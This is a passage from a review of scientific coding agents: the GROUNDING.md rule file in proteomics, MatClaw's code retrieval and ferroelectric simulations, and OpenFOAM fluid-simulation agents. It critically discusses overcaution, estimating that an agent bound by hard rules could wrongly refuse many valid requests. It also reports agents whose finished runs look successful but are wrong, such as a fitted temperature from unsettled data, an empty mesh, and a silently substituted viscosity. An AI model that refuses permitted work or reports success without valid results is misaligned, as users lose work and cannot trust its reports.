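These findings are in tension with the idea behind the file. Palmblad and colleagues want its authority to come from the community's agreement, but the model cannot easily verify who wrote a rule. If wording and position mostly determine whether the model follows a rule, one user's forcefully written CLAUDE.md can compete with the consensus of a whole field. Palmblad and colleagues changed their claim accordingly, from writing in April that GROUNDING.md "wins any conflict" with a plan or skill to writing by July that it was "intended to take precedence".

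They also want each agent to record which version of GROUNDING.md it used. A reviewer could then see which rules the agent had received and check the finished software against them. The record would be useful even if the agent had ignored some of the rules.

All six prompts in the test asked for something invalid. A newcomer to proteomics would probably make a reasonable request, such as "identify the proteins in these files", and the agent would introduce the mistake itself. The test leaves out this situation, which seems the most likely to cause trouble. The agent with half its decoys missing, for example, had no improper request to refuse. To find out whether GROUNDING.md prevents such mistakes, researchers would have to give agents ordinary tasks with and without the file, then check the code and count it as a success if it is valid.

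### How far the results carry over

Palmblad and colleagues acknowledge most of the test's limits and call it a proof of principle. Every session consisted of a single request, so they don't know whether an agent would still follow the rules after hours of work. One reason for doubt is a study, discussed in Vaughan's July article, in which reasoning models were more likely to lose track of an instruction the further back it was in the context.

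The authors tested only one model configuration. A stronger model might follow the system prompt more reliably, or it might already know enough proteomics to make the file less useful. They recommend that each group use its own harness to run prompts that break the rules, then rerun them after a model or software update to see whether the agent's behaviour has changed. They also acknowledge wider doubts about whether context files help, a question researchers have tested on ordinary programming projects.

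The tests of GROUNDING.md contained only invalid requests, so they did not measure how often the agent wrongly refuses valid ones. Even a low rate of wrongful refusals could be a nuisance if most requests are valid. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests break a rule, and the agent refuses all 20 along with 5% of the 980 valid requests. That adds 49 wrongful refusals, so about 70% of all refusals would be mistakes, and users would soon learn to work around the file. The 5% is invented, but the tests cannot rule it out.

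### Hard rules in a field that disagrees

Wrongful refusals are a particular risk where specialists disagree. The draft makes false discovery control a Hard Constraint, although Palmblad and colleagues acknowledge that proteomics has no consensus on how to calculate the false discovery rate robustly for spectrum matches, peptides, proteins or the positions of modifications. Researchers even disagree about whether to call it a rate or a proportion.

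In their introduction, the authors give a false discovery rate of at most 1%, estimated with targets and decoys, as an example of a non-negotiable rule. Applied literally, this rule would forbid some legitimate work. *De novo peptide sequencing rescoring and FDR estimation with Winnow* (2025) describes database search and *de novo* sequencing as the two main ways of identifying peptides. *De novo* sequencing works out the peptide from the spectrum itself, without a peptide database to which a program could add decoys in the usual way, so its users need another way to estimate errors.

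The draft rules avoid this problem by being less specific. HC-DECOY-01 applies only when a workflow relies on decoys, and HC-FDR-01 requires "valid" control without saying which methods are valid. But the agent then has to decide what counts as valid, which the file was supposed to settle. A list of accepted methods would give clearer guidance, but someone would have to keep it up to date.

Palmblad and colleagues reply that the file is a draft, and that the community could turn parts of the false discovery rule into Convention Parameters. An authoritative body could also choose one method and make it a Hard Constraint. They suggest that the Human Proteome Organization's Proteomics Standards Initiative could coordinate the process, with numbered releases and public discussion on GitHub. While specialists still disagree, it seems better to make any particular method a Convention Parameter,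 because a researcher with a good reason to use another one would get a warning and could continue.

The authors expect standards bodies to take time to reach agreement. In the meantime, the authors propose that language models draft grounding files, clearly labelled as provisional, from existing guidelines and reporting standards. They wrote their own proteomics draft with AI assistance. Vaughan warns that a team in a field with no standards body would have to write its own constraints, and might give one person's opinion the force of a Hard Constraint.

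## MatClaw: searching source code and manuals in materials science

A rule document such as GROUNDING.md can be short enough for an agent to load in full. The source code and manuals of a simulation library are far too long for that, so the agent has to search them. *MatClaw* (Zhang and Yakobson, 2026) describes a materials science agent that looks up library code before calling it. In the paper's tests, searching removed most of the mistakes about functions and settings, but the agent still ran simulations too short to show the physics in question.

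### An agent that writes its own Python

Many scientific agents can only use tools their developers wrote in advance. ChemCrow, an agent for chemistry, has 18 such tools, and extending it to another field would mean designing and testing more. MatClaw instead writes Python and runs it in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do. Its programs call libraries that materials scientists already use, such as pymatgen for crystal structures and DeePMD-kit for forces learned from data. The libraries prepare input for simulation programs such as VASP, send the jobs to a supercomputer and read the results.

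These libraries already check inputs and recover from common errors, so the agent benefits from specialists' work without anyone writing a new tool. The drawback is that the agent has to get the name, parameters and import path right each time it calls a function, and it can call any function in any installed library.

At every step the model writes four things in a fixed order: the current phase of the project, a plan, the code and a summary. The model generates text in sequence, so the code can follow the plan, and the summary describes the code as written. MatClaw saves the summaries to disk. When an old step drops out of the context window, the agent can scan the summaries and reload that step in full. MatClaw also keeps an experience log, a text file of lessons that both the agent and the researcher can edit during a run. The harness puts the current version of the log into the system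 prompt before each step.

### Splitting code into chunks

A search system first cuts its collection into chunks, the passages it can return. The simplest method cuts every few hundred tokens, wherever that falls. Suppose a library contains this invented class:

```python
class Thermostat:
    def set_target(self, temperature_K):
        """Set the target temperature in kelvin."""
        self.kT = temperature_K * BOLTZMANN
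```

If the cut falls before the last line, the first chunk has the function's name and the second has the conversion to energy. An agent that finds only the second chunk learns how the library treats the temperature but not which function to call.

Structure-aware methods avoid this by parsing the code into a syntax tree, which records where each class and function begins and ends, and cutting at those boundaries. *cAST* (2025) describes one such method and reports gains over fixed-size chunks in retrieval and code generation. Another method, code-chunk, also adds a header to each chunk that lists the enclosing class, the imports and neighbouring definitions.

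Zhang and Yakobson compared the methods on 300 questions about pymatgen, with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash as the model:

| Chunking method | 400-token chunks | 800-token chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed width | 96.0% | 94.3% |
| code-chunk | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| cAST | 94.3% | 95.0% |

MatClaw uses code-chunk for source code and credits its headers for the lead over the better fixed-width setting. The evidence is thin because that lead is one percentage point, or three questions. In a separate comparison of models, the same setup (Gemini 3.0 Flash, code-chunk, 800-token chunks and pymatgen questions) scored 98.7% rather than 97.0%. If two runs of one setup can differ by five questions, a gap of three means little. Cutting at syntactic boundaries is still a sensible default, but cAST did no better here than plain cutting at 400 tokens.

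The MatClaw repository includes a prebuilt index and a script that can rebuild it from the package versions on the user's machine. Running the script after each upgrade prevents the staleness that troubled Starsim's developers. The script can also add a new Python package or a folder of manuals to the index.

### Ranking chunks with BM25

MatClaw ranks chunks with BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s. It compares the words in a query $q$ with those in a document $D$, which here is a chunk:

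$$\text{score}=\sum_{t\in q}\frac{(k_1+1)\,f_t}{f_t+k_1 L}\;\text{IDF}(t),\qquad L=(1-b)+b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{avgdl}}$$

Here $f_t$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the chunk. The factor $L$ compares the chunk's length, $|D|$, with the average length, $\text{avgdl}$. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ are usually about 1.5 and 0.75. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives more weight to rare words. With $N$ chunks, of which $n(t)$ contain the word, a common version is

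$$\text{IDF}(t)=\ln\left(\frac{N-n(t)+0.5}{n(t)+0.5}+1\right)$$

If 2,000 of an index's 10,000 chunks contain "temperature" and 20 contain `temperature_K`, the terms' weights are about 1.6 and 6.2, so the exact parameter name counts nearly four times as much as the ordinary word.

The fraction limits how much repeating a word can raise a chunk's score. In a chunk of average length with $k_1=1.5$, a word that occurs once contributes its IDF multiplied by 1. Ten occurrences raise the multiplier only to about 2.2, and it always stays below 2.5. The term with $b$ lowers the score of long chunks because they contain more words of every kind.

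BM25 suits code because programmers must spell a function's name the same way everywhere. But it matches words without regard to meaning, so a query for "heat bath" would not match a chunk that used only the word "thermostat".

### Merging three searches

One way round that weakness is to search several times with different words. MatClaw uses three queries and merges the results by reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the BM25 scores and looks only at each chunk's position in each list:

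$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{k+\text{rank}_i(d)}$$

The default in the search library PyTerrier, according to PyTerrier's *Result Fusion*, is $k=60$. With that value, three invented chunks might score as follows:

| Chunk | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | Not found | Not found | 1/61 | 0.016 |
| B | 4th | 3rd | 5th | 1/64 + 1/63 + 1/65 | 0.047 |
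| C | 2nd | 1st | Not found | 1/62 + 1/61 | 0.033 |

Chunk B comes first although no query ranked it higher than third. Because the constant is large, first place adds only slightly more to a chunk's score than fifth, so agreement between queries matters more than one very good match. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009) found in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods* that fused rankings consistently beat the individual systems they combined. The method needs only ranks, so it can also merge lists from search systems whose scores are on different scales.

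### Word search or embedding search?

Embedding search, the main alternative to BM25, uses a neural network to turn each chunk and query into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get nearby vectors, so a query for "heat bath" could find "thermostat".

Ganji (2026) argues in *On Accelerating Grounded Code Development for Research* that word search is sufficient for research documents "at this stage". A laboratory's documents change often, and an embedding system has to compute new vectors whenever they do. General-purpose embeddings may also blur distinctions between technical terms. Word search makes a new document available almost at once and returns the same results for the same query. Ganji's system searches uploaded PDFs, such as the standards for 5G networks, first for the exact phrase, then for passages with all the words, then for passages with any of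 them.

Ganji's case for word search rests partly on the storage that vectors need, which depends on the size of the collection. Ganji calculates that a million papers, cut into 20 chunks each, would need about 120 gigabytes of vectors, but few laboratories search that many papers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding*, Nobile, Adelmann and Sadr (2026) indexed IPPL, a C++ framework for particle simulations, with 8,013 vectors of 768 numbers, which take up about 25 megabytes at four bytes per number. Preparing the index was still expensive because they had a language model write explanations of the code before embedding it. Ganji accepts that word search misses synonyms but reports no measurements of how often this matters.

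Zhang and Yakobson tested the agent on 500 questions about the VASP wiki, the software's online manual. It answered 498 correctly with BM25 and 495 with Google's Gemini embeddings. The embeddings were much better at ranking, however, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.91 against 0.48 for BM25. This measure is the average of one divided by the position of the first correct passage, so a system that always put the right passage second would score 0.50.

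They conclude that word matching is more reliable for looking up specific names. A difference of three questions in 500 is too small to support that, but it suggests that better ranking brought no visible benefit. The agent can read several passages, so it may not matter much whether the right one comes first or second.

A larger study, *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested where embeddings have an advantage. The researchers took descriptions of changes to real software and used each search method to find the files each change edited. They scored the rankings from 0 to 1, giving more credit for relevant files near the top. On 472 carefully written problem statements, embeddings led BM25 by 0.121 when both searched the same small chunks. When BM25 searched whole files, the lead shrank to 0.034, which could be due to chance. MatClaw can't simply switch to whole files,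 because its search results have to fit in the context window. On developers' own rougher descriptions, embeddings kept a lead of 0.059 to 0.125.

Embedding search's lead over BM25 was largest when the query lacked the code's rare words. So Xue and colleagues had a language model guess likely identifiers and add them to the query, and BM25 then matched or beat embedding search in all four sets of Python queries. A coding agent does something similar whenever it picks its own search terms. *Keyword search is all you need* (2026) describes an agent that searches PDFs from a Linux shell and changes its search pattern when an attempt fails.

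This probably explains why the choice of search tool made little difference to agents. Xue and colleagues tested plain text search, a word index and an embedding index on 96 tasks, and found that how often an agent edited exactly the right files varied by only about 4 percentage points between them. On a subset of 30 tasks, the rate ranged from 3% to 30% depending on the language model.

Small models may depend more on the search system than larger ones. Nobile and colleagues combined embeddings with exact lookups of file and function names, because embedding search can miss a name that the user typed. On 100 questions about IPPL, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.72 out of 1 with their index and 0.52 when it explored the code itself in Claude Code. Gemma 4, a newer model with 12 billion parameters, scored 0.675 with the index and 0.665 without it. OpenAI models wrote the questions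 and graded the answers, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain.

BM25 is a reasonable place to start for a group with a capable agent and a library whose code uses clear names. Embeddings are worth adding when users describe a problem in words that the code doesn't contain. On 539 queries that Xue and colleagues had set aside for a final test, combining both kinds of search scored 0.019 higher than embeddings alone, which is a modest gain for adding a second index.

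### What retrieval added

Zhang and Yakobson measured the overall effect of retrieval with four-option multiple-choice questions on pymatgen, VASP and jobflow-remote, a little-known package that sends jobs to supercomputers. The 300 pymatgen questions came from an existing benchmark, MatTools. For the other two sets, a language model wrote questions from each source file or manual page, and the researchers then checked them and balanced them across categories. The VASP questions cover topics such as which setting a task needs and how to restart a failed calculation. The jobflow-remote questions cover the package's functions, parameters, return values and usage.

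Gemini 3.0 Flash answered every question with and without retrieval:

| Collection | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pymatgen (widely used) | 90.0% | 98.7% | 8.7 | 87% |
| VASP wiki (specialised) | 85.8% | 99.4% | 13.6 | 96% |
| jobflow-remote (little known) | 76.3% | 97.3% | 21.0 | 89% |

Retrieval removed more errors the more obscure the subject was. Zhang and Yakobson attribute this to training data, since the model has seen a lot of text about pymatgen and very little about jobflow-remote. The last column shows that retrieval removed roughly nine in ten errors from each of the three collections, so it removed more on the obscure package only because there were more to remove.

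Three collections are little evidence for a general rule, and they differ in more than popularity: one is a manual, two are source code, and the pymatgen questions have a different origin. Other work has similar results, however. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) tested code generation with four less common Python libraries and found that retrieved documentation increased correct use of their functions by 83% to 220%. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' experiments, giving models the new library code generally helped with Starsim but not with the popular LangChain.

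Newer models need less help from retrieval with a popular library, but they still benefit from it. Across five models released between February and December 2025, accuracy on pymatgen without retrieval rose from 76.3% to 90.0%. Retrieval added 8.7 to 13.4 points for each model. GPT-4.1, released in April, scored 96.7% with retrieval, higher than any later model scored without it. Models from late 2026 may well have closed more of the gap on pymatgen, but they are less likely to have done so on a package that few people write about.

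Zhang and Yakobson describe the result as about 99% accuracy per API call (a call to a library function), but the test was multiple choice, which is easier than writing code without a list of options. A model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a score of 76.3% could mean that it knew only about 68% of the answers. As with the Starsim exam, the questions about VASP and jobflow-remote came from the kind of files that the agent could search, so the files nearly always contained an answer.

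### When error messages can replace retrieval

A multiple-choice test also gives the agent no chance to run its code and correct it. An experiment in formal mathematics shows how much that can matter. *ARIA* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that translates mathematical statements into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The agent searches Mathlib, Lean's main library, for existing definitions and writes new ones when it finds none. A translation counts as correct if it compiles and means the same as the original.

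Without retrieval, Aria's results on 14 conjectures in algebra fell from six correct translations to none. On FATE-X, a set of problems from doctoral exams and research papers, accuracy hardly moved, from 44% to 43%. The share of translations that compiled dropped from 69% to 61%. (The paper's discussion wrongly gives the compilation figures as final accuracy.)

Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the compiler. When Aria uses a name that Mathlib doesn't contain, the compiler reports it, and Aria has up to 16 attempts at each definition or statement. On FATE-X this was usually enough to find the right name by trial and error. When Aria had only one attempt, its accuracy on FATE-X fell to 14%, a much larger drop than removing retrieval caused. On the conjectures, the model without retrieval invented definitions, treated them as part of Mathlib and built on them, and retries could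 not fix the result.

In one of the paper's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro without Aria made an error similar to the invented `find_melting_point` in the aluminium case. Its translation of a conjecture about rings had the right mathematical idea but used `IsNil`, which Mathlib does not define. Aria first wrote a definition of `IsNil`, and its version compiled.

MatClaw can also read error messages, so retrieval probably adds less to its finished work than the question scores suggest. But trial and error is harder in materials science than in Lean. A compiler reports errors quickly, while a simulation with a wrong setting may wait in a supercomputer's queue before it fails, or finish without reporting an error.

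### How small error rates add up

Zhang and Yakobson argue that an agent needs accuracy near 99% because a project takes many steps. If each call succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ calls in a row all succeed is

$$P=p^{\,n}$$

In a run of 50 calls, the chance of making no errors is about 61% if each call is 99% accurate, 8% at 95% and 0.5% at 90%. Raising accuracy per call from 95% to 99% therefore makes a flawless run nearly eight times as likely.

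The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never repairs one, but neither assumption holds for MatClaw. An agent that misunderstands a function will tend to repeat the mistake wherever it uses that function. Errors then cluster in some runs, and more of the other runs are error-free than the formula predicts.

Repairing mistakes makes a bigger difference. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 5% of its calls but notices and fixes nine out of ten. Only 0.5% of calls then leave an uncorrected mistake, and the chance of completing 50 calls without one is $0.995^{50}$, or about 78%. That is higher than the chance for an agent that is 99% accurate but repairs nothing. In the demonstrations below, MatClaw recovered from its runtime errors, typically within one or two steps. The calculation therefore applies best to mistakes that produce no error message, such as a valid parameter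 in the wrong unit.

### What the agent did not know about its own simulations

Zhang and Yakobson then gave MatClaw three tasks on a single layer of CuInP₂S₆, a ferroelectric. Its copper atoms can sit above or below the middle of the layer. When most are on the same side, the layer has an electric polarisation. An electric field can reverse the polarisation by pushing the atoms to the other side.

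The first task was to train a force field, a fast model of the forces between atoms, by copying a published model. The agent had to choose which simulations to learn from. It ran each for one picosecond (a trillionth of a second) of simulated time and trained two models. It achieved a force error of 0.082 eV/Å, meeting the target of less than 0.10 eV/Å. The code worked, and the whole job took 44 minutes.

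The model was still unreliable. A copper atom needs about ten picoseconds or more to cross the layer, and the training runs were too short to include a crossing. The agent had drawn its test data from equally short runs, so the test could not reveal that crossings were missing.

For a second attempt, the researchers gave the agent a paper on this material, told it to save the method in its experience log, and required at least 20 picoseconds of simulation per temperature. Copper atoms now crossed often. The agent also learned from the paper to train several models and compare their predictions. Structures on which the models differed slightly were worth adding to the training data, while those on which they differed wildly were probably unphysical. In a run at 1000 K, this rule left only 26 of 501 structures.

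The final error was 0.098 eV/Å, higher than the first attempt's 0.082, because the test now included the difficult crossings. Comparing the two scores alone would have led to choosing the wrong model. The researchers introduced the paper and the 20-picosecond rule at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

To find the Curie temperature, above which the polarisation disappears, the agent ran simulations at 11 temperatures and reported 230 ± 35 K. But its measure of polarisation was higher at 350 K than at 300 K, although heating should have reduced it. The simulations near the transition had not run long enough to settle, but the agent fitted a value anyway.

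The researchers then required the agent to run a pilot simulation near the transition and confirm that the polarisation had equilibrated. In the pilot, the polarisation kept switching direction, so its average could be near zero even when the layer was polarised. The agent switched to a measure that ignored direction, extended the runs near the transition and reported a transition temperature of 261 ± 10 K, in 8 steps instead of 17.

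Experiments on bulk crystals give about 315 K, so the agent's answer could still be wrong despite its narrower uncertainty. The researchers therefore had the agent repeat the calculation for the bulk material. It obtained 343 ± 5 K, close to the roughly 340 K that the force field's creators had reported for the same model. This suggests that the agent's procedure was sound, and that the remaining difference from experiment came from the force field and from simulating a single layer.

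**Searching for a switching pattern.** The third task was to find a field and temperature at which copper atoms flip one after another along a chain. This time the prompt specified how to measure the pattern and what value would count as clear. The agent ran 14 simulations over seven rounds, made no coding errors and found a suitable condition at 50 K. The best value, 0.32 picoseconds per site, came from one simulation and was just above the threshold of 0.30, so a repeat could fall below it. Still, the agent chose its next conditions sensibly, lowering the temperature when random flipping hid the pattern and weakening the field when all the atoms flipped at once.

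Searching the source code could not have prevented the failures in the first two tasks. The code shows how to set a simulation's length, but not what length the physics requires. Zhang and Yakobson attribute the failures to missing tacit knowledge, but the rule for selecting structures was in a published paper, so for that part of the problem the agent only needed to be told what to read.

The one-sentence requirements depended more on the researchers, who added them after seeing what had gone wrong. One, "at least 20 picoseconds", applies to copper atoms in this material and could be far too short for another. The other, "verify convergence before the full sweep", applies to almost any simulation of a phase transition, so a group could add it to the experience log, or a community could add it to a rule document, before the first failure.

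## OpenFOAM agents: worked examples and error messages in fluid simulation

Agents for OpenFOAM, a widely used open-source package for simulating fluids, search for complete worked examples, whereas MatClaw searches mainly for function names and parameters. OpenFOAM comes with more than 200 tutorial cases, so an agent can copy the one closest to the request and adapt it. When a run fails, the error message usually names the file and setting at fault. With the tutorials and error messages, agents can finish most benchmark runs, but a finished run can still produce the wrong flow.

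### What an OpenFOAM case contains

A case is a folder of text files that describes one simulation. A program called a solver reads the files and solves the equations of motion. Each solver suits one kind of flow. For example, icoFoam handles smooth flow of a single incompressible fluid, while interFoam handles two fluids, such as water and air. The files define the mesh, which divides the space into cells, and the boundary conditions, such as the speed of the air at an inlet.

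The usual beginner's case is the lid-driven cavity, a square box of fluid with a sliding lid that drags the fluid round. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmFoam*, list the basic files of a case, and Kumar (2026), in *IteraSim RAG*, gives the standard settings for the cavity:

| Folder | File | Contents for the cavity |
|---|---|---|
| `system` | `blockMeshDict` | 20 × 20 cells across a 0.1 m square |
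| `system` | `controlDict` | Time step of 0.005 s, end time of 0.5 s |
| `system` | `fvSchemes`, `fvSolution` | Numerical methods and tolerances |
| `constant` | `transportProperties` | Viscosity of 0.01 m²/s |
| `0` | `U`, `p` | Lid speed of 1 m/s, other walls at rest, and pressure conditions |
| Top level | `Allrun` | Commands to build the mesh and start the solver |

These files depend on one another. If the mesh file names the lid `movingWall` and the velocity file names it `lid`, the solver finds no velocity condition for that wall and stops.

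Numbers in different files also have to match. The Courant number measures how many cells the fluid crosses in one time step:

$$\mathrm{Co}=\frac{U\,\Delta t}{\Delta x}=\frac{1\times 0.005}{0.005}=1$$

Here $U$ is the speed, $\Delta t$ the time step and $\Delta x$ the cell width. icoFoam generally needs this number to be no higher than about 1. An agent that halves the cell width but keeps the time step can raise it from 1 to 2, and the solution may diverge even though each file is valid on its own.

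Many mistakes produce helpful error messages. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that stopped with "Unknown mixture type perfectGas". The log listed `pureMixture` as the supported option, and switching to it fixed the immediate failure.

### One request in Foam-Agent 2.0

*Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among six agents with separate prompts. One example request is for a simulation of Bénard convection, in which a fluid heated from below circulates. The request gives the size of the box, a time step of one second and a duration of 1,000 seconds. It sets one wall at 301 K and the other at 300 K without specifying which is hotter, and it leaves out the solver and the viscosity.

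The first agent classifies the request and searches for similar tutorials. It uses four embedding indexes, one each for folder layouts, file contents, run scripts and command documentation, so it can search the folder layouts alone when deciding which files to create. Another agent prepares the mesh.

A writing agent then produces the files in order of dependency: first `system`, then `constant`, then `0`, and finally the run script. Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Foam-Agent*, the companion paper, express this step as

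$$C_i=\text{LLM}\big(T_i,\;K_i,\;\{C_j\}_{j\in \text{Pre}(i)}\big)$$

where $C_i$ is the content of file $i$, $T_i$ is the instruction for writing it, $K_i$ is the retrieved material, and $\text{Pre}(i)$ is the set of files that it depends on. When the agent writes the temperature file, for instance, its prompt already contains the physical properties.

The prompt also states that the "Similar case reference is always correct" and tells the model to use a close match as a template, so the tutorial can supply the missing solver and viscosity. But a tutorial is only correct for its own problem, and the model still has to identify which values need to change.

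Next, the system runs the case. If the run fails, a reviewing agent receives the error messages, the case files and a similar tutorial. After the first attempt, it also receives a record of earlier fixes, with an instruction to try something different. The agent proposes a correction, and the system rewrites the affected files and runs the case again, up to ten times in the experiments.

The reviewer's prompt forbids changes to anything the user specified. Without that rule, an agent might stop a crash by raising the viscosity, which often stabilises a simulation but changes the problem. The rule can't protect values the user left out. If the user didn't say which wall was hot and the agent chose the top one, the warm fluid would stay above the cool fluid and never circulate, but the run would still finish. The companion paper's version of the request specifies a hot bottom wall, the direction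 of gravity, the solver and the viscosity.

### Documents or error messages?

Yue and colleagues tested Foam-Agent on 110 cases, ranging from simple laminar flow to combustion, and counted a case as a success if it ran. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Foam-Agent succeeded on 88.2% of cases, compared with 55.5% for MetaOpenFOAM, an earlier system that also retrieves tutorials and corrects errors. With GPT-4o, the rates were 59.1% and 17.3%. Switching from GPT-4o to Claude raised Foam-Agent's success rate by 29 points, nearly as much as the 33-point gap between the two systems with Claude.

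They also removed parts of Foam-Agent to see what each contributed. These are the success rates with Claude at the higher of two randomness settings:

| Version | Without reviewer | With reviewer | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single index | 44.6% | 84.6% | 40.0 |
| Layered indexes, no file dependencies | 45.4% | 86.4% | 41.0 |
| Layered indexes and file dependencies | 57.3% | 88.2% | 30.9 |

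Layered retrieval improved the first draft, adding 12.7 percentage points over a single index when there was no reviewer. With the reviewer, the advantage fell to 3.6 points, or four cases out of 110, which could easily be chance. Writing files in order of dependency also helped mainly when there was no reviewer, but it roughly halved the average number of corrections per case, from 1.87 to 0.96. The reviewer added at least 30 points to every version, and in the full system it increased token use by only about 9%.

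Every version in the table had access to the tutorials, so the table doesn't show that documents matter little. The reviewer received a similar tutorial along with the error messages, so some of its gain may come from the tutorial. A proper test would include one version with error messages but no documents, and another with neither.

According to Kumar's survey of earlier systems, OpenFOAMGPT completed one of six cases with GPT-4o and no retrieval, and all six with OpenAI's o1 and retrieval. The model and the retrieval changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

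SwarmFoam, a system developed by Yang and colleagues, corrects only the first error before running the case again, because a single mistake can cause a string of later errors. In one example, the first error came from a missing `rhoFinal` entry in `fvSolution`. On ten text-only cases with the same model, SwarmFoam used 84% fewer tokens than Foam-Agent, and their pass rates did not differ significantly. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, SwarmFoam passed 84% of a wider set of 25 cases, and switching off the reviewer reduced the pass rate by 60%.

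### Results with newer models

The Foam-Agent figures are a poor guide to current models because they come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which both date from 2024. Xiao and colleagues tested newer models in February 2026, on a separate set of harder cases from the same benchmark suite. They used OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent, rather than building a team of agents. They replaced its system prompt with instructions to find the closest tutorial, copy it, change as little as possible, and keep correcting the first error in the log until the run reached its end time.

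On nine tasks close to existing tutorials, the agent, using MiniMax-M2.1, completed four runs with the default prompt and nine with the new one. In seven of those nine, the flow was also close to the reference solution (a normalised squared error below 0.1). The agent found its tutorials with ordinary file and text searches, so it needed no index.

The agent could read error messages under either prompt. With the default prompt, it often fixed simple mistakes but then chose settings that did not keep the simulation stable. A tutorial supplies a set of values that already work together, which an error message about one file can't do. But the new prompt also told the agent never to stop before the end time, so the tutorials may not explain all of the improvement. Each task ran only once per prompt.

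A stronger model needed less of this help. On four cases with flow around an obstacle, GPT-5.2 completed every run under both prompts, though the tutorial-based prompt gave it a better first mesh in two cases. MiniMax-M2.1 produced only one usable mesh, even with the tutorial-based prompt. Preliminary simulations of high-speed combustion often crashed, and corrections based on the log did not reliably stabilise them.

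### Finding, finishing and getting the flow right

Published success rates for OpenFOAM agents measure different things. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, report results for ChatCFD, which scores the physics of a case as well as whether it runs. The table compares its results with those of Foam-Agent 2.0 and Kumar's IteraSim RAG:

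| What the score measures | System | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected terms in the retrieved text | IteraSim RAG | 28 | 77.9% |
| Runs that finish | Foam-Agent 2.0 | 110 | 88.2% |
| Runs that finish | ChatCFD | 315 | 82.1% |
| Physical fidelity | ChatCFD | 315 | 68.1% |

IteraSim RAG's score comes from the retrieved documents, before the agent writes any files. Each case has a list of expected terms, such as the names of files and turbulence settings. If retrieval finds $m$ of $n$ terms, the score is

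$$s=0.8\,\frac{m}{n}+0.2\,z$$

where $z$ is 1 if the text includes the right solver's name and 0 otherwise. Kumar leaves a full test of the agent's own cases to later work. All the benchmark's reference cases ran to the end, but those came from hand-built tutorials, so they only show that the benchmark itself works.

IteraSim RAG also has about 1,200 lines of expert notes on solvers, boundary conditions and numerical settings. On a separate set of 30 queries, removing them lowered the score from 75.6% to 25.5%. This drop is weaker evidence for curated documentation than it looks, because the score rises with the presence of technical terms and the notes are full of them. It doesn't show that an agent with the notes would produce better simulations. Kumar also has a financial interest in the company that develops the system.

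Qu and colleagues say that ChatCFD's fidelity score combines checks of the conditions, physical models and features of the flow. If the completion and fidelity percentages are both shares of all 315 cases, about 44 more cases finished than passed the physical checks.

Kumar built a case that shows how an agent can miss a wrong boundary condition. It simulates turbulent flow over a step with a model that tracks $\omega$, the rate at which turbulence loses energy. Kumar set the boundary condition at the wall to `zeroGradient` instead of the correct `omegaWallFunction`. The solver converges without a fatal error, but its log fills with warnings about negative values of $\omega$, which are physically impossible. An agent that looks only for fatal errors would report success.

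Geometry errors can also go undetected. In two of Xiao and colleagues' obstacle cases, MiniMax-M2.1 built a mesh with no obstacle in it. In a third, it copied a tutorial's mesh without moving the cylinder to the requested position. OpenFOAM's mesh checker tests cell quality, so an empty rectangle can easily pass.

Repairing an error can also introduce a wrong value. Kumar deleted the viscosity from a lid-driven cavity case, and the solver stopped with a message that the entry `nu` was missing. The agent found the right file and entered $1.5\times10^{-5}$, roughly the viscosity of air. The run finished, and Kumar reports that it recovered the standard solution. But the standard cavity has a viscosity of 0.01. The Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity, depends directly on this value:

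$$\mathrm{Re}=\frac{UL}{\nu}=\frac{1\times0.1}{0.01}=10 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1\times0.1}{1.5\times10^{-5}}\approx 6{,}700$$

If the deleted entry had the standard value, the agent got the case running again but simulated a very different flow. The error message identified the missing entry but did not include its value.

### Checks before and after the run

MOOSE, a framework for simulations that combine several kinds of physics, uses structured input files that specify the mesh, materials, boundary conditions and outputs. *MOOSEnger* (2026) presents Idaho National Laboratory's agent framework for MOOSE. According to *Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant* (2026), the agent retrieves documentation and examples, drafts or edits an input file, and calls MOOSE-specific tools to check the file and run it.

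Foam-Agent finds most of its mistakes by starting the simulation. Checking the input first can prevent a failed run caused by a mistake such as a misspelt setting, but the check would accept a viscosity of $1.5\times10^{-5}$ even if the case needed a different value. MOOSEnger had documents and checking tools available, but its results still depended substantially on the choice of model. It succeeded on 90% of its tests with GPT-5.2 and 76.5% with Gemma 4, an open-weight model that a laboratory can run on its own computers.

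Qu and colleagues also checked the results after the run. They gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 30 tasks, mostly on urban wind, some of which required two or three related simulations. Each task was worth up to 60 points for complete files and records, and up to 40 for numbers that an independent program could recompute or verify. The basic agent scored at least 60 on 28 tasks but earned points for its numbers on only 6. With WindPilot, a framework that checks the agent's settings and results as it works, the agent earned points for its numbers on 17 tasks.

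Giving the agent a separate computing environment and prompts that spelled out each task's requirements barely changed its average score on the same 28 tasks, which was 62.3 compared with 62.6. The average rose to 70.5 on all 30 tasks once WindPilot also checked the files and had a model review the evidence. Each task ran only once per version, and several features changed at each stage, so the comparison can't show which check helped most.

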